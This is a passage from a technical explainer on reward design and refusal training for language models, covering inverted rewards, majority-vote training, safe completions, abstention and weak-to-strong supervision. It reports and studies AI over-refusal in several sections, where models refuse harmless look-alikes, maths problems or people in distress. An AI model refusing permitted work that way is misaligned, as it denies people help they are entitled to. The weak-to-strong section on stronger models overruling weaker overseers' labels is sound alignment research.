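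For J to be negative, the overseer must also reject good outputs, as it does when its answer key is wrong. If the key lists 12 for a maths problem whose right answer is 15, the checker rejects every correct solution and approves every wrong one that ends in 12. J is then negative on that problem, however accurate the rest of the key is.

### A sign error that inverted the whole reward

OpenAI researchers once accidentally trained a model on a fully inverted reward. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used human ratings to train GPT-2 to continue texts in a positive style. A change to their code flipped the sign of the reward. An inverted reward would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the term that kept the policy close to the original model, and the text stayed fluent. The instructions had told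 raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

Reversal was the right repair here because the ratings were informative and the error affected all of them. Swapping the sign back restored the original J. Nobody's confidence was low, so a confidence threshold would not have caught the error. It would have been better to run a quick test before training, scoring some outputs known to be good or bad and checking that the good ones scored higher. Ziegler and colleagues suggest a mechanism that lets any rater stop a training run.

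Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, deliberately inverted a reward. They trained a model to write maths solutions with wrong final answers, with a bonus for solutions that a reward model rated as convincing. They wanted convincing mistakes to use as rejected responses in DPO. In one example, the reward model scored the wrong solution 3.34 and a correct one 3.21. Both cases show that a policy with an inverted reward can remain fluent and persuasive, so a quick look at its writing may not reveal the problem.

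### Training only on wrong answers

Negative rewards can help even when the overseer is accurate. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained two Qwen models on maths problems with answer keys. In one version, they gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 and left right answers out of the training. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers to a problem is right. Penalising only wrong answers improved on the starting model across values of k up to 256, and it often matched or beat PPO and GRPO. Rewarding only right answers improved pass@1 but lowered pass@k when k was large.

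The two versions differ because training learns from a small sample of answers. If it could average over every possible answer, they would be identical, because any probability that wrong answers lose must go to right ones. With a small sample, rewarding a right answer concentrates probability on that particular solution, while penalising a wrong answer spreads probability over all the alternatives, including correct solutions the policy hasn't yet produced. Rad and colleagues' model predicts a similar narrowing in GRPO, where the most common good solution gradually crowds out the others.

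This kind of training also avoids much of the squeezing effect. The policy generates its own negative examples, so training seldom penalises very unlikely answers.

The method needs a capable starting model because the labels never show a right answer. If a problem has one right answer and the policy gives it probability r, the average upward push on that answer's logit is r(1 − r), which is 0.16 at r = 20% and 0.001 at r = 0.1%. If the policy never produces the right answer, training only moves it from one wrong answer to another.

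Training on wrong answers alone also depends on reliable verdicts. Zhu and colleagues checked final answers against a key, so nearly every penalty fell on a real mistake. The unsure overseer that rejected 55% of bad outputs and 45% of good ones has a J of only +0.1, and this training would include no rewards for correct answers to offset its mistaken penalties. Zhu and colleagues found that even with accurate verdicts, performance eventually fell under this training, and they recommend keeping the rewards for right answers at a tenth of their normal weight.

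### Penalties that hold back correct answers

In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that penalising wrong answers in GRPO sometimes caused the probability of correct answers to rise very little, or even fall, during training. They call this lazy likelihood displacement, after the similar effect in DPO.

This happens because GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage. If a wrong solution follows the same first five steps as a correct one and makes a mistake in the sixth, the penalty also lowers the probability of the five good steps. This counteracts the effect of the correct solution's own reward.

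Deng and colleagues' remedy uses the correct answers in the same group to find the tokens in wrong answers whose penalties do most to hold down the probability of the correct answers. It then reduces the penalties on those tokens. This improved results on maths benchmarks for models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

The two studies are compatible. Zhu and colleagues measured how often the trained model solves problems, while Deng and colleagues measured the probability of particular correct answers during training. A policy can improve overall even though its penalties make the improvement smaller than it could have been. The remedy needs at least one answer in the group that is known to be correct, so it can't help when the overseer is unsure about all of them.

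### When the majority is wrong

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a policy without an answer key, using a vote among the policy's own answers as the overseer. The policy answers each question many times, the most common answer counts as right, and every response that gives it earns a reward.

If the most common answer is wrong, the vote rejects every correct response and approves some wrong ones. J is then negative on that question whenever a correct response is present. Even so, most of the individual rewards can be right. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRUER*, give an example with 32 responses, which appears below beside a case with more scattered errors:

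| | Concentrated errors | Scattered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with the most common answer, which is wrong | 18 | 6 |
| Responses with the correct answer | 10 | 2 |
| Responses with other wrong answers | 4 | 24 |
| Rewards that are right | 12.5% | 75% |
| J | −0.82 | −0.20 |
| Gap between good and bad advantages | −1.65 | −0.51 |

In the scattered case, the vote picks the wrong answer but correctly gives no reward to 24 other wrong responses. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) uses this to explain how a policy can end up better than the votes that trained it, and identifies concentrated errors as the real danger. In the table, the push in the wrong direction is about three times stronger when the errors are concentrated, which supports the view that they are more dangerous. But the push is in the wrong direction in both cases, so 75% correct rewards do not guarantee that training on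 the question helps.

J can be positive overall even when it is negative on these questions. When Shen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 370 maths problems with majority voting, the vote approved 98% of correct responses and 58% of wrong ones. That gives an overall J of +0.41, although J was negative on every question with a wrong majority and at least one correct response.

Swapping the rewards on a question with a wrong majority would make J positive. In the concentrated case, it would reward the ten correct responses along with four wrong ones. In the scattered case, it would reward two correct responses and 24 wrong ones, which is a much weaker signal. The trainer would also first have to know which majorities are wrong, and can't learn that from the vote.

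### Doubt as a penalty

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, penalise some of the policy's own doubtful answers. Their method, Selective-Complementary Reinforcement Learning (SCRL), sorts the answers to each question into three groups:

- **Positive**: the most common answer, if at least 37.5% of responses give it and it leads the second most common by more than 12.5 percentage points.
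- **Negative**: any answer that fewer than 12.5% of responses give, if the policy was also at least as uncertain as average while writing those responses.
- **Unlabelled**: everything else.

The uncertainty is the entropy of the policy's next-token probabilities, averaged over the response. The reward for a positive answer is its share of the responses. For a negative answer, it is that share minus 0.125, so a negative answer that appears twice in 32 responses gets −0.0625. A small extra term lowers the reward for all answers written with above-average uncertainty.

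Suppose the 32 responses include ten that answer 7, eight that answer 12 and two that answer 15. No answer reaches 37.5%, so the method gives no positive label. If the responses that answer 15 had above-average uncertainty, training makes them less likely. Like a complementary label, this rules out an answer without choosing another. The penalty is small, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so its effect depends on its size relative to the other rewards in the group. If one response in a group of 16 has a small penalty and the rest have exactly zero, the penalized response's advantage is −3.9.

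With 32 responses per question, SCRL compared with majority voting as follows:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-3B: voting | Qwen2.5-3B: SCRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: voting | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: SCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | 2.6% | 8.4% | 16.8% | 26.9% |
| AMC | 39.4% | 41.5% | 65.7% | 66.9% |
| MATH-500 | 66.9% | 68.2% | 85.7% | 85.6% |
| Minerva | 31.6% | 29.5% | 14.5% | 41.6% |
| GPQA | 25.0% | 25.7% | 25.5% | 25.4% |

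The largest gain is on Minerva, where voting made the 7B model's training unstable. AIME25 has only 30 questions, so the smaller model's gain there is less than two questions. On the other benchmarks, the differences are about two points or less.

Yan and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time, using the smaller model:

| Version | AIME25 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.4% | 41.5% |
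| Without the negative labels | 1.2% | 37.7% |
| Without the uncertainty condition | 3.6% | 39.3% |
| Without the strict rule for positive labels | 3.9% | 41.8% |
| With fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 | 5.1% | 39.8% |

The negative labels mattered most on both benchmarks. Without them, the model scored below its starting level of 1.9% on AIME25. The uncertainty condition also helped on both, which suggests that labeling answers as wrong based on rarity alone mislabels too many correct ones.

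### Correct answers that are rare

A rule that penalises doubtful answers and leaves the rest alone also has a J, which is the share of bad responses it penalises minus the share of good ones. If it penalises 30% of bad responses and 5% of good ones, J is +0.25. On a hard question, the policy may produce the correct answer only occasionally and with low confidence. If the rule penalises 60% of the good responses and 30% of the bad ones there, J is −0.3, and training removes the answer that the policy most needs to learn.

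Yan and colleagues report that the negative labels were almost always right on AMC. This is a clear improvement on chance, because the untrained model answered 23% of AMC questions correctly, so a negative label assigned at random would be right 77% of the time. The same accuracy would be little better than chance on AIME25, where 98% of the untrained model's responses were wrong. An auditor should check how often the rule penalises correct responses, especially on questions that the policy rarely gets right.

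On such questions, only the uncertainty condition protects the correct answer. If one response in 32 is correct, its share is 3%, far below the 12.5% limit. Correct responses tend to be less uncertain. In the smaller model, entropy averaged 0.208 for correct responses and 0.288 for wrong ones on AIME24, a similar set of problems. But the gap was much smaller on MATH-500 (0.245 against 0.272), and averages are weak evidence about the hard questions where a correct answer is most likely to be both rare and uncertain.

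SCRL did worse than voting with the smaller model on Minerva, a set of physics-based problems. Yan and colleagues explain that answers there can differ in rounding or form, which splits the correct answer into several small groups, so the method gives too few positive labels. The splitting could also push versions of the correct answer below the 12.5% limit and expose them to penalties.

### Checking the majority with limited supervision

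TRUER, the method from Shen and colleagues, uses a small set of questions with known answers to train a separate model, called the rectifier, to detect wrong majorities. The rectifier reads a question and a proposed solution and gives a score from 0 to 9. Its training puts extra weight on popular wrong answers and unpopular correct ones, the cases where a vote fails. The rectifier then stays fixed while the policy trains on new questions.

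For each new question, the rectifier first checks the most common answer and accepts it if the score is at least 5. If it rejects that answer, it checks the second most common one. If it accepts neither, or can't reach a clear verdict, no response gets a reward and the question has no direct effect on the policy. In the example with 18 wrong and ten correct responses, two correct verdicts would move the reward to the ten correct ones. A simple swap would also reward the other four wrong responses.

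In the Llama experiment, the share of correct rewards rose from 75.7% with voting to 96.1% with TRUER, and J rose from +0.41 to +0.92. TRUER also beat voting in all nine combinations of model, benchmark and rectifier that Shen and colleagues tested. They repeated one combination with three random seeds, and on AMC23, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 55.4% with voting, 60.0% with TRUER and 64.7% when it trained on the true answers.

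The rectifier accepts some wrong answers and rejects some correct ones. In one test, it accepted 18% of wrong answers, compared with 52% before its special training. When Shen and colleagues applied both methods to the same 92,160 responses, TRUER removed 73% of the false approvals but increased the number of false rejections. The total number of wrong rewards fell from 5,100 to 3,365. If the rectifier often rejects correct answers on some type of question, the policy may get no reward on those questions, or may be rewarded for a wrong answer that came second in the vote.

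## Refusal training and the treatment of doubt

After training, the policy has to act on its own doubts, and its training largely determines how much doubt leads it to refuse a request. It may refuse because the request could be harmful, or because it doesn't know the answer, and the two kinds of refusal often sound alike. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses requests such as "How can I find the phone number for [target]?" If the target is fictional, there is no right answer. If the target is a real person with a private number, an answer may exist, but the policy shouldn't help find it.

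### When a small chance of harm justifies refusing

Suppose a request has probability p of being harmful. Refusing a harmless request costs B, helping with a harmful one costs H, and the other two outcomes cost nothing. The expected cost of refusing is (1 − p)B and the expected cost of helping is pH. Refusing is therefore cheaper when pH > (1 − p)B, or

p > B/(B + H).

If H is 99 times B, the threshold is 1%.

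Now suppose 100 requests arrive, each 5% likely to be harmful, and the policy refuses them all. About 95 are harmless, so the refusals do about 95B of harm, while answering everything would have done about 5 × 99B = 495B. Refusing was the right choice because answering a harmful request does much more harm than refusing a harmless one, even though each request was still 95% likely to be harmless.

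The loss from refusing isn't always small. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, gave language models posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. One small model, Phi-4-mini, refused or otherwise failed to engage with 21% to 28% of them, depending on the dataset. Such a refusal can be a safety failure, because it leaves a person in distress without a proper response. If the loss from refusing is 11 times as large as in the first example and H stays the same, the threshold rises from 1% to 10%, so a policy should respond when the estimated chance of harm is 5%.

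### Refusals are not labels

A developer might label the 100 refused requests "harmful" and train the next model on them. About 95 of those labels would be wrong. The first model estimated a 5% chance that each request was harmful, but the next model would be trained as if the chance were 100%.

The error can spread beyond those requests. Suppose the next model is smaller and can't distinguish the 100 requests from 900 similar ones, each of which has a 0.5% chance of being harmful. On average, 0.95% of the 1,000 requests are harmful, which is just below the threshold, so a model trained on the true outcomes would answer them. But the log labels 100 of the 1,000 "harmful", so a model trained on it would estimate the risk at 10% and refuse all of them, including about 990 harmless ones.

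An audit that used the log as its reference would also be circular, and the first model's refusals would look 100% accurate.

The log should instead keep the estimated probability and the decision in separate fields. A trainer can then use 5% as a soft label, and can recompute the decisions if the costs change. A refusal shows that the estimated risk was above the threshold, which is a much weaker statement than "this request is probably harmful". (The earlier example of approvals that were good evidence but usually wrong separates evidence from probability in a similar way.)

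### How refusals spread to harmless requests

Even correct labels can teach a policy to refuse too much. The question "How to kill a python process" is about stopping a computer program, but it shares words with violent requests. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, studied how safety training affects such look-alikes by fine-tuning three base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. As training went on, the models refused both harmful requests and harmless look-alikes more often. Early in training, the smallest model had about a 10% chance of refusing even ordinary prompts, such as one about how hurricanes form.

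Lu and colleagues explain this by suggesting that the model processes harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes in similar ways. A training step on one prompt changes the model's parameters in some direction, and it affects another prompt to the extent that the second prompt's gradient points the same way. If a harmful request has the gradient (3, 1) and a look-alike has (2, 2), a step that raises the refusal score of the harmful request by 10 units raises that of the look-alike by 8. If the look-alike's gradient were (−1, 3), the step would not affect it. Lu and colleagues measured this overlap on 25 prompts of each kind. It was high before safety training and stayed high throughout, so the training did little to separate the two kinds.

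They then added a stage before the safety training. It used 500 harmful requests and 250 look-alikes, and pushed the model's internal representations of the two groups apart without teaching it to refuse anything. They compared this with simply adding the look-alikes to the safety training data:

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes refused: standard training | 28% | 66% | 41% |
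| Look-alikes refused: with look-alikes added | 31% | 47% | 41% |
| Look-alikes refused: with the separation stage | 17% | 29% | 15% |
| Safe responses to harmful requests: standard training | 72% | 95% | 93% |
| Safe responses to harmful requests: with the separation stage | 81% | 94% | 91% |

The look-alikes in the table come from OR-Bench, a benchmark that the separation stage did not use. That stage roughly halved refusals in the two larger models with little loss of safety. However, it also lowered Llama's accuracy on one set of science questions from 45% to 39%, and an AI judge preferred Llama's responses to those of the standard version in only 46% of comparisons.

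Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, looked at which words a model learns to refuse. A harmful request usually contains harmless parts. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video includes "Can you help me" and "create a video". Training pairs the whole text with a refusal, so the model can learn to refuse the harmless parts too. The same problem arose when unlikelihood training penalised every word of a sentence that contained a phone number.

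To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from a cabinet legally. GPT-4o then rewrote each harmless version three times, moving further from the original each time. Before safety training, an uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of the harmless versions. After safety training that gave refusals 20% of the weight and ordinary instructions 80%, it refused 71%. It refused 71% of the first rewrites, 64% of the second and 45% of the third, so refusals became less common as the wording moved away from the harmful requests.

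Their remedy was to train on these harmless versions with helpful answers, in place of general instructions. They needed only 248 of them, compared with about 22,000 general instructions:

| | Before safety training | Refusals plus general instructions | Refusals plus matched harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School maths problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 96% | 1% |
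| Database tasks refused (SQL-1K) | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| Hard look-alikes refused (OR-Bench) | 17% | 100% | 59% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The matched requests greatly reduced over-refusal, but the model also answered more harmful requests. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the original level, but this model still refused more than the untrained version on all five of their tests of harmless requests. Refusing 96% of maths problems is unusual. Lu and colleagues used general instructions from the same dataset and saw much less over-refusal, so over-refusal depends heavily on the training recipe.

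Both studies suggest that the added harmless examples have to resemble the harmful ones, so that only the harm distinguishes them. The relabelling error does the reverse, since it marks all the requests that most resemble harmful ones as harmful.

Refusal training can also fail by producing too few refusals, as it did when likelihood displacement moved probability from refusals to compliant answers.

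### Scoring the output instead of the request

A model that can only answer fully or refuse cannot give a partial answer, which can be better than either. In the example with a 5% risk, the average loss per request is 0.95B for refusing and 4.95B for a full answer. Suppose a general answer without the dangerous details leaves a harmless user 0.3B worse off and does only 5B of harm when misused. Its expected loss is 0.95 × 0.3B + 0.05 × 5B ≈ 0.54B.

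OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give such answers. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that earlier models, such as o3, learned to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent. Two requests for the same information could therefore get a full answer and a flat refusal. Safe-completion training judges the response instead. It first teaches the model to choose between a direct answer, a general answer within safety limits, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then gives each response the reward

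r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A response can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. With made-up scores for a risky request, the reward works like this:

| Response | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
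| General explanation and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

The safety score measures how serious a violation is, so a score of 0.5 means a minor violation, not a 50% chance of a severe one. If a trainer used the overseer's confidence as the score instead, a fully helpful answer with a 50% chance of being dangerous would earn 0.5 and beat the bare refusal, although the cost rule would reject any such answer whose chance of being dangerous was above 1%.

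Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, where the information could be used for good or harm. The two models were about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts, except that the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with o3. GPT-5's safety rate was 9 points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones, but those models differ in much more than their safety training.

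The largest gain in helpfulness was on malicious prompts, where the average score of safe responses rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, provide a better check. In the comparison of otherwise identical models, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, against 87% for the refusal model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal model's in 30%.

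GPT-5's unsafe responses were also less serious than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

### General answers can still be unsafe

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models adjust their help to the user's intent. The benchmark has 115 sets of prompts, each containing a harmless, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, with the same subject and level of detail, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken.

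General answers were a poor safeguard. When models responded to a dual-use prompt with a high-level answer on the requested topic, the answer was unsafe 58% of the time, compared with 52% for direct answers. When models turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that, 19% of answers were unsafe. An answer can leave out the steps and still reveal a weak point or a useful strategy. These figures don't prove that being general makes an answer more dangerous, because models may give general answers to the riskier prompts. But the 0.54B in the example depends on the harm being small, and removing procedural detail doesn't guarantee that.

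Small changes in wording also affected whether models answered safely. Models gave safe answers to all five versions of a dual-use prompt in 53% of cases and unsafe answers to all five in 21%. In the other 25%, some versions got safe answers and others got unsafe ones, although the meaning and ambiguity of the prompt stayed the same.

To find out why models answered some prompts unsafely, Uppaal and colleagues showed each model those prompts again and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. Some models chose an unrestricted answer, so they had not recognised the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, although it had not limited its original answers. A better estimate of risk would help the first group much more than it would help GPT-5.4.

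Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading and was least reliable on the dual-use prompts. In a check against four people, its harm scores on those prompts differed from the human average by 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, while a single person's score differed from the average of the other three by 0.56. The gap between 58% and 19% is large enough to take seriously, but small differences between models are not.

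### Training models to say "I don't know"

R-Tuning, introduced in 2023, was an early approach to questions whose answers the model doesn't know. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trainer first finds the questions that the model answers incorrectly, then fine-tunes it to reply "I don't know", or something similar, to them. Because the new reply is an abstention, nobody has to know the right answer to write it.

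Sorting the training questions can introduce errors. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and the trainer asks it only once, there is a 40% chance that the question goes into the "I don't know" group. R-Tuning can also teach too much caution. Zhou and colleagues applied it to models that consult retrieved documents. When all the documents were irrelevant, these models already tended to refuse questions they could have answered, and R-Tuning made this worse. Training on a mixture of relevant and irrelevant documents reduced the over-refusal.

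A model can only learn when to answer "I don't know" if something distinguishes its wrong answers from its right ones. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this distinction is often missing. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland, which the paper calls an unassociated hallucination. A model may also answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it has learned a strong association between the two names, which the paper calls an associated hallucination. Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the person's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They counted an error as associated if blocking changed the predictions more than it did for the average correct answer.

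They trained Llama-3-8B to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to one type of error while keeping its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. They then tested it on 200 new questions of each type:

| Errors used in training | Unassociated errors refused | Associated errors refused |
|---|---|---|
| Unassociated | 82% | 28% |
| Associated | 23.5% | 33% |

Even a model trained directly on associated errors caught only a third of new ones. The model trained on unassociated errors refused 28% of associated errors and 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so its refusals did not distinguish associated errors from correct answers.

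When Cheang and colleagues compared a correct answer with an associated error, the model's confidence, measured by the probability of the answer's tokens, identified the error about half the time, which is no better than chance. It identified unassociated errors 86% of the time. Refusing when confidence is low therefore removes many blind guesses but leaves mistakes about familiar subjects. Those mistakes made up 14% of the answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of those about the least popular.

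### Rewards for refusing, and an instruction that mattered

Reinforcement learning can reward abstentions directly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave a correct short answer a reward of 1, a wrong one 0 and a refusal 0.1. An answer with probability p of being right earns p on average, so the policy gains by answering whenever p is above 10%. More generally, if a refusal earns r and a wrong answer loses c, answering pays when

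p > (r + c)/(1 + c).

With r = 0.1, a penalty of c = 1 for wrong answers would raise the threshold from 10% to 55%. The rewards therefore determine how often the policy may be wrong when it answers.

The results fit this calculation. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, training cut a small Qwen model's wrong answers from 70.6% to 13.0% of all questions, while correct answers fell from 2.7% to 1.8%. About 12% of the answers the trained model still gave were right, just above the 10% at which guessing becomes worthwhile. On an easier set, TriviaQA, wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9% and correct ones rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. In another model, the drop in wrong answers came early and most of the rise in correct ones came later, so it learned to refuse faster than it learned to answer correctly.

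The learned caution can depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained a model on prompts, half of which explicitly told it to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed this instruction from all the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The model had learned to refuse only when told that it could. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Anyone who tests refusals should use the system prompt that users will get.

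### How the two kinds of refusal interact

Son and colleagues compared the two kinds of refusal inside six models. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts: a question with no knowable answer, an unsafe request, and a nearly identical answerable version of each. For each kind of refusal, they averaged the difference in the model's internal activations between the prompts it should refuse and their answerable versions. The two averages pointed in similar directions, scoring 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

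The overlap was uneven. A simple classifier trained to recognise unsafe requests from a model's activations also distinguished unknowable questions from answerable ones with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on unknowable questions was only 58% to 63% accurate on unsafe requests, where guessing would give 50%. Signs of the specific reason for refusing appeared mainly in the last layers. Son and colleagues suggest that a model first selects refusal and then the reason for it.

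If the two kinds of refusal share part of their machinery, training one may change the other. Son and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three models on "I don't know" data, safety data or both. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each version refused on XSTest, a set that includes harmless look-alikes:

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 26.4% | 35.3% | 82.8% |
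| Knowledge only | 59.6% | 54.8% | 68.6% |
| Safety only | 12.4% | 20.4% | 79.6% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 15.2% | 18.2% | 32.4% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 74.8% | 65.8% | 84.2% |
| Both mixed together | 16.0% | 22.4% | 35.8% |

Teaching Llama and Qwen to admit ignorance made them refuse many more harmless requests that had nothing to do with missing knowledge. The order of training also made a very large difference. Son and colleagues think that putting safety training first suppresses responses in general before knowledge training can make refusals more selective.

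The safety data also taught the models not to refuse harmless requests, so another explanation is that putting it last repaired the over-refusal that the knowledge training had caused. The results for Llama and Qwen fit this well, since mixing the two datasets worked almost as well as putting safety last. Gemma's results fit less well, because safety training alone barely reduced its refusals. Either way, a trainer who adds "I don't know" examples late in training should repeat the over-refusal tests afterwards.

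### What to measure

A policy that refuses everything never gives harmful help, and one that answers everything never over-refuses. An evaluation therefore needs at least three measures:

- **Harmful help**: how often the policy gives an unsafe answer, and how serious the harm could be.
- **Over-refusal**: how often it refuses harmless requests, or questions it could have answered.
- **Answer quality**: how correct and useful its answers are, including partial answers.

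The prompts should come in matched sets like those in *OpenSafeIntent*, which change the intent and keep the task the same. Otherwise, a policy that reacts to technical vocabulary could seem to recognise harmful intent because the harmful prompts in the test were more technical. Matched sets also show whether failures fall on the same tasks. Suppose a policy responds safely to 90% each of the harmless, dual-use and malicious prompts. It is safe on every version of 90% of the tasks if its failures all fall on the same tasks, but on every version of only 70% if they all fall on different ones.

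When a model can refuse questions it doesn't know the answer to, its refusal rate doesn't show whether it refuses the right ones. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, test this in two passes. The model may refuse questions in the first pass, then has to answer the ones it refused in the second. Suppose it refuses 20 of 100 questions and gets 60% of the others right. If it also gets 60% of the refused questions right (12 of 20), its refusals were no better than random, but if it gets only 2 right, they were well chosen. Pan and colleagues use such results to calculate a Refusal Index, which estimates how closely a model's chance of refusing follows its chance of being wrong. Changing the prompt to make models more or less cautious affected this index much less than it affected accuracy or the refusal rate.

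The best trade-off between harmful help and over-refusal also depends on how common harmful requests are. Son and colleagues' Llama refused 69.4% of the harmful requests in a benchmark called AdvBench when safety training came last, and 95.4% when it came first. Suppose, for simplicity, that users' requests resembled the test prompts, that every harmful request the model didn't refuse led to harm, and that H is again 99 times B. The total cost per 1,000 requests would be:

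| Share of requests that are harmful | Knowledge, then safety | Safety, then knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 453B | 786B |
| 5% | 1,658B | 939B |

The order that Son and colleagues prefer does better in the first row and worse in the second, and the two orders do equally well when about 2.3% of requests are harmful. Real requests include fewer harmless look-alikes than XSTest does, so both models would over-refuse less often in practice than this calculation assumes. A developer would need refusal rates from a sample of real traffic before using it to choose between them.

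## When the trained model decides which judgments to reverse

Several of the methods that reversed preference labels let a reward model, or the policy itself, choose which labels to reverse. This makes most sense when the model in training has more knowledge of the task than its overseer, because its disagreement with a label may then be the best sign that the label is wrong. But mistaken reversals are also hardest to catch in that case, because the overseer may not recognise the right answer.

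### Weak-to-strong training

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this situation experimentally in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). A small language model stood in for a human overseer, and a much larger one stood in for a future AI system that outperforms people. They trained the small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those weak labels. They then measured how much of the gap the large model recovered between the small model's accuracy and the accuracy it would reach itself if trained on true labels. If the small model is right 60% of the time and the large one would reach 90% with true labels, reaching 75% with weak labels recovers half the gap.

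The large models nearly always beat their supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model already has most of the relevant knowledge, so weak labels only need to show it what the task is. But the large models also learned some of the supervisors' mistakes. To reduce this, the team added a confidence term to the loss:

(1 − α) × (loss on the weak label w) + α × (loss on the model's own prediction h).

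Here w is a probability, h is the large model's prediction rounded to 0 or 1, and α sets how much the model's own prediction counts. The formula amounts to training the model towards the target (1 − α)w + αh.

Suppose the weak label gives an answer a 10% chance of being correct, but the large model's prediction rounds to "correct". With a weight of α = 0.75 on the model's prediction, the target is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 1 = 77.5%, which reverses the weak label's judgment. With α = 0.5, the target is 55%, which also reverses it, but with α = 0.2 the target is 28% and the judgment stands. Burns and colleagues used 0.75 for the largest models and 0.5 for the others. They raised α from zero over the first fifth of training, so the model learned from the weak labels before its predictions could reverse them.

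Rounding discards information about how confident the model was, because a prediction just above the cut-off counts as much as one near certainty. Burns and colleagues also adjusted the cut-off so that exactly half of each batch counted as "correct". This suited their balanced datasets but would work badly for rare classes. If only 3 of 32 requests in a batch were harmful, the rule would still label 16 as harmful, at least 13 of them wrongly. They note that unbalanced data needs a different share.

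With the weakest supervisor and the largest model, the confidence term raised the median share of the performance gap recovered across 22 language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped little, or did harm, when the two models were close in ability and on tasks where larger models did worse even with true labels. In reward modelling, ordinary training on weak labels recovered only about 10% of the gap. The best remedy there was to train the large model first on the text of the responses, without preference labels, rather than to add the confidence term.

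The term worked mainly by making the large model copy fewer of its supervisor's mistakes, so its success depended on those mistakes being hard to copy. Burns and colleagues made them easy to copy by adding the weak label to each prompt as a hint. Average recovery was then 0.2% without the term and 4.6% with it, and the second figure was too variable to distinguish from zero. They warn that future models may be very good at predicting human errors.

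Later tests of the term gave mixed results. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports a slight improvement with GPT-2 models. It used α = 0.2, though, at which the model can overrule a weak label only if the supervisor's confidence is below 62.5%. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tried the term on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with GPT-2 as the supervisor:

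| Accuracy | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 64.7% | 64.9% | 67.2% |
| Trained on weak labels | 77.9% | 65.9% | 72.0% |
| With the confidence term | 82.2% | 62.2% | 73.4% |
| Selective method | 83.3% | 68.6% | 75.1% |
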